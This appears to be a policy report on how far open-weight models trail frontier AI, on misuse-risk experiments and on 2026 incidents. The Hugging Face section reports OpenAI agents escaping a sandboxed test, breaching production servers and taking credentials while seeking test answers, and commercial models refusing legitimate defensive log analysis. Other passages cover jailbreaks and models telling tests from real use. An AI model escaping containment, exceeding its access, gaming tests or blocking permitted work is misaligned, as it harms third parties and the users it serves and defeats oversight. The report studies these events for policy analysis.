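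Some errors make open models look worse than they are. Testers often run these models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published results. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it did not tune its set-up for them.

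All these measurements use models that outsiders can test, but developers may have better, unreleased ones. The gap between laboratories could therefore be larger than the gap between their products. The public figures are more useful for estimating when others will get a capability than what the leading developer can already do in private.

The lag also varies widely between tasks, so a single figure can mislead. PYMNTS reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, so there was no lag on that test. The July results suggest a much longer lag in writing software exploits.

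### What a lag means in capability

A lag of a few months matters more when the frontier is moving faster. One way to measure that speed is to track the length of the tasks models can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, the leader can complete tasks 2^(*L*/4) times as long as a follower *L* months behind can.

| Measurement | Follower and field | Lag | Leader's advantage in task length |
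|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general | 3 months | 1.7 times |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open models, general | 4 months | 2 times |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, cyber | 4 to 7 months | 2 to 3.4 times |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months | 2.8 to 3.4 times |
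| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4, general | 8 months | 4 times |

If task length doubles every four months, then when the leader can do 16-hour tasks, a follower four months behind can do 8-hour tasks, and one seven months behind can do tasks of just under five hours. If task length doubled only every seven months, the leader's tasks would be about 1.5 times as long as the first follower's and twice as long as the second's. The same lag in months therefore means a bigger difference in ability when progress is faster.

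The factor does not show whether the difference matters. A model that can handle half a day's work may be nearly as useful for many office jobs as one that can handle a whole day's, but for an attacker, a small difference may determine whether an exploit works.

### What drives the spread

Epoch's data include training compute estimates for some models, which give a rough idea of how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls. GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, an estimate Epoch labels speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. This is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. Their performance effect appears in the same months, because by the time Kimi K2.5 came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 6 points higher.

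The elevenfold saving took six months, whereas cheaper training alone would have taken almost two years at the rates that Pilz and colleagues collected. Some of the difference may reflect faster progress in algorithms since those rates were collected, or an error in the estimate for GPT-5. Followers may also learn a lot from the leaders through published methods, staff who change jobs, or distillation.

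Running a model of a given capability has become cheaper too. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. These comparisons overstate the savings from using GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4, because closed developers also sell newer, smaller models at low prices. Cheap access to last year's frontier capability therefore does not depend entirely on open weights. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar abilities, and found that DeepSeek's model cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the test.

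The largest open models still need powerful servers, but in August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance frontier models had reached no more than a year earlier. Once that level of capability can run on such a card, control over cloud services would do little to keep it from anyone.

It is difficult to say how much distillation contributes. A follower that copies a leader's answers can skip some of the work of finding out what good answers look like. This may have become more valuable as developers put more compute into post-training, which teaches a model particular skills after its initial training on general text. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training took about 5% of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Qian thinks that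 China's industry for specialised post-training data is at a very early stage, so its developers would have reason to look for a substitute.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, many people believe distillation explains much of China's recent progress, but several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. An allegation of distillation against Alibaba is also disputed. Benchmark scores cannot settle these disputes, because a model that learned from a rival's answers may score the same as one that learned from human experts.

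Uneven abilities are weak evidence of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so poor at exploits. This would make sense if American models refused to write exploits for the public, since a model trained on their outputs would then have few examples to learn from. But Moonshot may have put less effort into that skill.

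A better test may come from the leaders' attempts to stop distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026 and that developers now hide more of their models' reasoning. If Chinese models fall further behind, distillation probably mattered. However, the United States tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, which would make a wider gap harder to attribute to distillation. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to chips. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, but this is a forecast, and Raschka's December figures do not yet show it.

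The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in model performance. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period if Nvidia's grew faster. The estimate compares two companies rather than two countries. Nvidia sells to much of the world, and Chinese laboratories have rented its chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. China's disadvantage is therefore probably smaller than the 25 to 1 implied by the 2026 figure, and Alexander's estimate of 10 to 1 may be more accurate.

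Qian considers advanced chips and memory the main constraint on Chinese developers and argues that talent will not make up for the shortage. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and a shortage of chips leaves their researchers less freedom to test ideas. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

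On Alexander's scale, a tenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of one to two years, but the measured lags are three to eight months. Chinese developers evidently offset much of their disadvantage. They can, for example, concentrate their chips on a few training runs and avoid experiments that others have already shown to fail. A chip shortage may hurt them more when they need to serve millions of customers or run thousands of AI systems on research, and comparisons of single models do not measure the capacity to do either.

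### How long an advantage lasts

A company's lead over its closest American rivals lasts weeks more often than months. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model that scored between 155.3 and 156.6 on Epoch's index. That 1.3-point range equals about five weeks of progress at the frontier's usual rate and is well within the margin of error. A company therefore has little time for extra testing unless it has a better model that it hasn't released.

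The United States can expect Chinese developers to match a new general capability three to eight months after its public release. The lower end of that range comes from public benchmarks and from lags measured soon after a follower's release, so six months is a better guess than three. Six months also seems reasonable for difficult cyber work, although a sudden jump like the one in April 2026 may take longer to copy. Since the best Chinese models have usually been open, the rest of the world gets a similar capability at about the same time as China.

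These figures measure how long a particular capability stays exclusive. The lead can last much longer, because the leader keeps improving while others catch up with its older models. A country might stay six months ahead for years without having any capability to itself for more than six months. Epoch's estimates of the average gap between open and closed models rose from three months to four, even though training became far cheaper. The two effects that Pilz and colleagues describe would produce this pattern.

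If the leader paused, the follower might take longer than the measured lag to catch up, because copying becomes less useful as a follower approaches the frontier and is impossible beyond it. The extra time would depend on how much Chinese progress relies on distillation and published methods, which the measurements so far do not show.

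## Experiments on what wider access adds to misuse

If open-weight models match the American frontier within about six months, almost anyone can soon use abilities that only a few companies had. Whether this makes misuse worse depends on what people could already do without these models. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little to the risk if an encyclopaedia explains it too.

### The marginal risk test

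In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a test that later studies of open models have adopted. It assesses marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond what closed models and older tools, such as web search, already allow. An assessor names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the harm they already do and the defences they already face, and looks for evidence that open models add to the harm. The assessor then considers how easily new defences could deal with any added harm, and states what remains uncertain.

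Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, against these steps and judged six incomplete. They argued that none of the six could show on its own that open models had made society less safe, though they did not call the studies wrong. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. One of the paper's own examples shows that the test can still count against openness.

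Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models pose a considerable marginal risk of sexual images of real people being made without their consent. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 of them. But open models let users with no expertise make them of a particular person on a laptop, and nobody could withdraw the models. Kapoor and colleagues found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. This second finding assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools than attackers have.

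The answer also depends on the baseline. A new open model may add almost no risk of misuse compared with the open models people can already download, but a lot compared with offering the same model only as a monitored service. The test does not weigh the added harm against the benefits of a release, and it cannot cover kinds of misuse that nobody has foreseen. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

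### A trial with laboratory novices

Reading about a laboratory technique is easier than carrying it out, so tests of what a model knows about biology may overstate how much it would help an attacker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people from the Boston area who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells.

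The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
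| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main outcome, four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, which is too few to show that AI is useless to novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had really doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect almost two times in three.

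After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. They also tracked 22 stages of the work, and for 21 of them, the share of people who completed the stage was larger in the AI group than in the group without AI. So AI probably gave these novices modest help. It may have given them none, but it is unlikely to have tripled their chances on a typical task.

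The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in a harder task they often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

The trial used only closed AI models, so it measured the effect of AI ability, not of publishing weights. Still, without classifiers, these models resemble what anyone can download once open models catch up. Within six months, the open model Kimi K2.5 had nearly caught up with GPT-5, which the trial added partway through.

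The trial is a poor guide to later models, which may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology tools had already reduced errors in sequence analysis. They also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI published its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers acted as skilled attackers to estimate the worst-case risks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attackers are technical experts with at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could not build a comparable model but could train gpt-oss further. The researchers used OpenAI's own methods to train copies of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests and to get better at biology or hacking.

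They compared these copies with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model is rated High if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

The altered biology model scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and about the same as o3 on tests from SecureBio, a non-profit organisation. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as the original gpt-oss. Extra training did little to improve the model's hacking ability. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, mostly because of general failings such as wasting time and giving up too soon. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*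 (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or hacking even after this training.

OpenAI was evaluating its own model, gpt-oss, but it did not give the other open models the same extra training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. However, Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple software tools and small training datasets, so a real attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss.

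The hacking result was soon out of date. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in July 2026, although the testers had told it what to do and given it initial access to the network, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The two studies used different tests, so comparing them does not show exactly how much open models improved, but the reassuring result for gpt-oss clearly does not extend to open models released a year later.

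Wallace and colleagues also point out a weakness in the marginal risk test. A series of releases can add a lot of risk even if each adds only a little to what is already available. Suppose ten successive open models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 15% over the model before. After the tenth, the attacker's chance is about four times what it was before the first. They therefore recommend that developers consider the total risk as well as the marginal risk.

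### How readily models refuse

Many would-be attackers have neither expertise nor a million dollars, so it also matters how readily a model helps someone who simply asks. In September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports how they responded to a common jailbreaking technique, which words requests to get round a model's refusals. DeepSeek R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

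The American models in the evaluation included gpt-oss, which is open, so the evaluation doesn't cleanly compare open models with closed ones. The gap may be due more to how much work each developer put into safety.

The best Chinese models have since improved in some ways. In July 2026, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 clearly malicious cyber requests. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused to develop exploits when the request wasn't openly malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. That same month, CAISI and its British counterpart found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work either.

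CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. CAISI's biology test measured whether models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

The marginal risk of an open model also depends on whether closed models refuse harmful requests. If the more capable models reliably refuse, a weaker open model can still add risk. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws in software that powers the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 earned 38%, but it was tested without safeguards that ordinary customers cannot disable. If those safeguards would prevent more than about 44% of its successes, GLM-5.2 is more useful to an attacker, despite being less capable.

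### Making open models safer

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material, instead of training it to withhold what it knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, and for some of them first filtered out documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed between 8% and 10% of the documents, and even a more selective version added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

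The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests but knew much less about the filtered subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on those subjects, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. Light filtering may achieve little, however. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such reduction.

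A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool, though that person could also read the information without the model. None of the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. They also concede that 10,000 steps is not much training. Finding good training material may be a bigger obstacle, since the fairly harmless research datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. That could stop a novice, but the attacker in OpenAI's study had at least a million dollars for computing alone.

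The experiment also used small models that were weak even for their size. A frontier model might infer some of the missing knowledge.

Filtering training data withholds knowledge from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way round this, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a project of the software company AE Studio and Anthropic. During training, material on a sensitive subject changes only a separate module for that subject, which the developer can later switch off or delete. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, a single training run produces 16 possible combinations of modules. In their experiments, one GRAM model with 800 million parameters could match any of five models trained separately on filtered data.

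A developer could publish the weights without the modules and let vetted researchers use the complete model. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the research promising for open models. But Anthropic described the results as preliminary, had not used the method in any of its products and was not sure it ever would. The largest model the researchers tested had five billion parameters, according to *Anthropic Develops GRAM* (2026). A published model without its modules would probably also share the weakness of a filtered one, because users could supply the missing information.

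Neither method lowers the risk much if another developer publishes an equally capable model without it. Amodei similarly thinks safety tests would have to be global, and so include China, to be effective.

### Attackers, defences and later models

These experiments estimate how much AI improves an attacker's chance of success, but the number of successful attacks also depends on how many people try. Everyone in the novice trial had agreed to attempt the tasks for pay, so the trial could not show whether AI would lead more people to attempt an attack. The AI users were more likely to start on the tasks, which hints that it might. If AI made each attacker 1.4 times as likely to succeed and doubled the number who tried, there would be 2.8 times as many successful attacks.

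The effect of a 1.4-fold increase also depends on the starting rate. It would add one successful attack every 250 years if one would otherwise succeed every century, and one every 25 years if one would otherwise succeed every decade. Laboratory trials cannot establish which starting rate is closer to the truth.

The experiments also leave out most real defences. Participants in the novice trial took their materials from a stocked inventory, while a real attacker would have to obtain them and might encounter a supplier who checks orders. For hacking, the effect of defences depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss-120b would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking exercises. An attacker searching public code for flaws can make that many attempts in private, but somebody would probably notice them on a live network.

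Tests at release cannot cover everything people will later do with the weights, which may include adding better tools or more training. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes these tests less reliable. Wallace and colleagues thought that if AI kept improving at a similar pace, even small open models might reach OpenAI's High level.

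## What restricted releases and incidents have shown

Experiments on misuse leave out most of the people who find and repair flaws in real software. In 2026 Anthropic gave some of them early access to a model it withheld from the public, and OpenAI later did something similar. The same year, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company. None of these cases was a controlled experiment, and the companies involved supplied much of the evidence. Still, they show how restriction works in practice, including some effects that neither its supporters nor its critics had stressed.

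### A head start for some defenders

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

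The Firefox browser is the best-documented case. Its developers published their monthly totals in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*:

| Period | Security bugs fixed in Firefox |
|---|---|
| Each month of 2025 | roughly 20 to 30 |
| February and March 2026 | 60 to 70 a month |
| April 2026 | 423 |

Anthropic claims that Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Mozilla fixed 423 in April, and its monthly figures imply between 240 and 360 for 2025, so the claim holds for April's total. It may not hold for the bugs found with Mythos Preview, which number about 308. These are the 271 that Mozilla credited to the model and fixed in Firefox 150, plus about a third of the 111 others that Mozilla found itself. Outsiders reported the remaining 41 of the 423.

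Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Firefox bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* suggested that many were minor because the official advisory credited only three to Claude, but Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself under a few entries. Mozilla usually rates bugs by the kind of crash they cause, without building an attack, so a high rating does not mean that an attacker could have used the bug. An intruder would normally need to combine several bugs to take over the browser. Nobody knows how many attacks the fixes prevented.

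Restricted access was not the only cause. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model that Mozilla describes as publicly available, had already found 22 security flaws in Firefox. The monthly total had more than doubled before April. Mozilla also built software that lets a model run test cases to check suspected flaws, which removed most of the false alarms that had made earlier attempts impractical. People then had to write the repairs, and more than 100 contributed code. A small project could receive the same list of flaws and be unable to fix them.

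Supporters of restriction can cite Firefox as a case where an adaptation buffer was put to good use, and the facts mostly support them. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws before criminals could search for them with the same model. (Mozilla says an elite human researcher could have found all of them, so a few attackers may have known about some already.) Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, made a stronger claim in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, where he called the defects "finite" and said defenders can "finally find them all". Some weeks later, his colleagues wrote that they had not yet found all the hidden bugs in Firefox, and programmers keep adding new code.

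### Who had to wait, and for how long

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, by Anthropic's count. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the slow part of the work was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including many in power, water, health care and communications, sectors it said the first group had not represented well. Toner would harden these operators' systems first, but they started two months after the large technology companies.

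Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. After the expansion, about 200 organisations had access, at most 0.2% of that number. That share understates the benefit, because a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. The programme helps much less with a program that only one hospital uses, or with an open-source project that no partner examines. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, complains on his blog antirez that open-source maintainers outside these programmes miss bugs they could otherwise find, while well-connected or determined attackers will get strong models anyway.

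Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in cyber ability the same month. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards good enough to release such a model widely. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, which it described as similar in capability to Mythos Preview, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Fable 5 came with safety classifiers, and partners could use Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards.

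The partners therefore had a few weeks' lead over a competing developer and about two months' lead over the public, who got a version with safeguards. Their lead over users of open-weight models was longer, since even Kimi K3, in July, was far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws. Two months was long enough for Mozilla to fix many flaws, but a water company that joined in June had only a week.

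### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The order came from the Commerce Department in a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the department had sent it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export-control powers of this kind. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5's release.

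The reason for the order is harder to establish. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

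Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company repeated the tests on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the report (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). If the tests are right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese model.

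The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

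Supporters of openness have a strong case here, because one letter shut down a commercial model worldwide within hours, and no government could do that to weights people have already downloaded. Customers could move to Anthropic's older models, which limited the damage, but having several suppliers would not have helped much if they all answered to the same government. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for. Selected American organisations regained access after the government approved it on 26 June, and foreign partners waited longer.

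Anthropic could correct the fault for all users at once, which supports the argument for restriction that the power to recall a closed model makes it safer. It is less clear whether officials used that power well. Nothing in the published evidence suggests that Fable 5 was more dangerous than its competitors in the way Amazon described.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, accuses Anthropic of making the open-weights letter's argument on its own behalf in June. The accusation is partly right, because Anthropic did appeal to marginal risk by pointing to what other models could already do. But Anthropic also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, whereas the letter's signatories were mainly arguing against new restrictions.

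### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using an isolated environment with no direct internet access to test how well its models could attack software. It ran the models without safety classifiers to measure the most they could do. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a program that connected the environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that the models were looking for the answers to the test.

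The research institute METR counted about 700 OpenAI agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained credentials and some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report, cited in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

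Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the unusual activity. But *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI employees first saw signs of an escape on the weekend after the announcement, about five days after the attack ended. In late August OpenAI conceded that it could have responded earlier to some of the signals. By then Anthropic and Meta had said that their models had also broken into real systems during pre-release tests.

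Sanfilippo takes the incident as evidence that the first serious AI accident will probably happen inside a frontier laboratory, with an unreleased model. He thinks leaks and accidents there matter more than open releases, which come after testing. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said the incident proved that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. The facts support a narrower conclusion, that keeping the model private did not protect other people from it and that a rule about publishing weights would have made no difference.

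They give less support to the idea that publishing would have been safer. OpenAI had turned off its models' safeguards for the test, and anyone can do roughly the same to an open-weight model. OpenAI claims that its normal safeguards would have prevented the attack. According to its report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold in the ordinary ChatGPT set-up. That result comes from OpenAI's tests of its own product, but if it is even roughly right, there would be more such attacks if many people ran equally capable models without safeguards. OpenAI could also deactivate and encrypt the prototype afterwards, whereas a developer can't deactivate copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

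The incident also weakens a common argument for closed models, that their developers can watch what the models do. OpenAI had records of its agents' actions but noticed too late to protect anyone.

### Refused by the stronger models

After the break-in, Hugging Face first asked leading commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Their safeguards blocked the work, because a request to analyse real attack commands looks much like a request to carry out an attack. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers and did in hours what it says would usually take days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) notes that this kept credentials and attack data inside the company.

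For this purpose, a model about four months behind the frontier on cyber was more useful than the best models, because it did the work they refused. A weaker open model can be more valuable to an attacker for the same reason. The new Fable classifier, which had been in use for only two weeks, may have contributed to the refusals, but Anthropic's older classifiers would probably have blocked live attack commands too.

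The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also stresses that the rescue came from a Chinese model. A broad American ban on such models could have denied American companies this option. Other open models exist, but a defender under attack has little time to compare them.

The incident gives only limited support for open weights. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face understand the attack, but by Hugging Face's account a separate AI system that sorts security alerts detected it first. Hugging Face said explicitly that its experience was no argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need one. Developers can also help defenders without releasing open weights, by vetting them in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, but only after the attack.

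### The limits on Astra

OpenAI applied this kind of vetting to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's own scheme for rating cyber capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI planned to release Astra to the public without its most advanced cyber functions, which would go first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In a post quoted by ITPro, OpenAI said it aimed to equip trusted defenders "before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale".

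Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and critical infrastructure companies, but that OpenAI declined to name them. Anthropic had at least named its main partners, whereas outsiders cannot tell which sectors or countries were left out of Astra's testing. Davidson and colleagues would want independent bodies to check who has such abilities, which is difficult when the list is secret. Fortune also reports that OpenAI regards defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue, so OpenAI both decides who counts as a trusted defender and profits from selling to them.

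OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might sometimes flag legitimate work. Supporters of restriction can accept this if vetting is quick and fair, but supporters of openness will ask what happens to defenders who haven't been vetted. Hugging Face had no suitable access when it was attacked, even though it was a well-known company, which suggests that smaller organisations would fare worse.

### What the record of misuse leaves out

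In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude, a closed model, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The attackers tricked the model into treating the work as legitimate security testing and broke into a small number of their targets. Anthropic detected the campaign, banned the accounts and warned the victims. Advocates of open weights can fairly say that closed models' safeguards fail too. Their opponents are also right that there would have been no accounts to ban if the attackers had used a downloaded model, although the ban came after some of the damage.

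The public knows about this campaign because Anthropic could examine its customers' activity, which nobody can do for copies of an open-weight model on private computers. If attackers carried out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 equally harmful ones with open models, and developers detected and published 30 of the first group while investigators traced 3 of the second, the published record would contain ten times as many cases involving closed models. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, which would be needed to correct the record.

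Even the victim of an attack may be unable to tell what kind of model the attacker used. In its first account, Hugging Face wrote that it did not know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. The answer became public because OpenAI looked through its own systems and admitted responsibility.

Misuse of open models comes to light when it leaves evidence that others can examine. The sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues discuss are the best-supported example, because the victims can see them. Cases in cybersecurity are harder to assess. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware it called LameHug, which used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to write commands for collecting files from infected computers. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. The case is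 good evidence that attackers have used an open model in a real operation. It does little to show that the model made them more dangerous, because a programmer could have written the simple commands in advance. The malware also reached the model through an online service, so the attackers were not running the weights on their own machines.

The record of closed models is also incomplete, because developers decide which incidents to publish. They have more reason to report a foiled attack, which makes them look vigilant, than an accident of their own. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their models' break-ins only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The number of published incidents is therefore not a reliable way to judge whether open or closed models have done more harm, but the incidents do show that closed models have caused damage, both when customers misused them and when developers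 lost track of them in testing.

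## Historical cases: the atomic bomb, the missile gap and encryption

The incidents of 2026 are too recent to show the effects of a race or a release over decades. With older technologies, historians can compare what leaders believed about a rival with what the rival was doing, and can see what happened when a technology spread and when it did not. But there are only a few such cases, and all of them differ from AI in important ways.

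### The race against a German bomb

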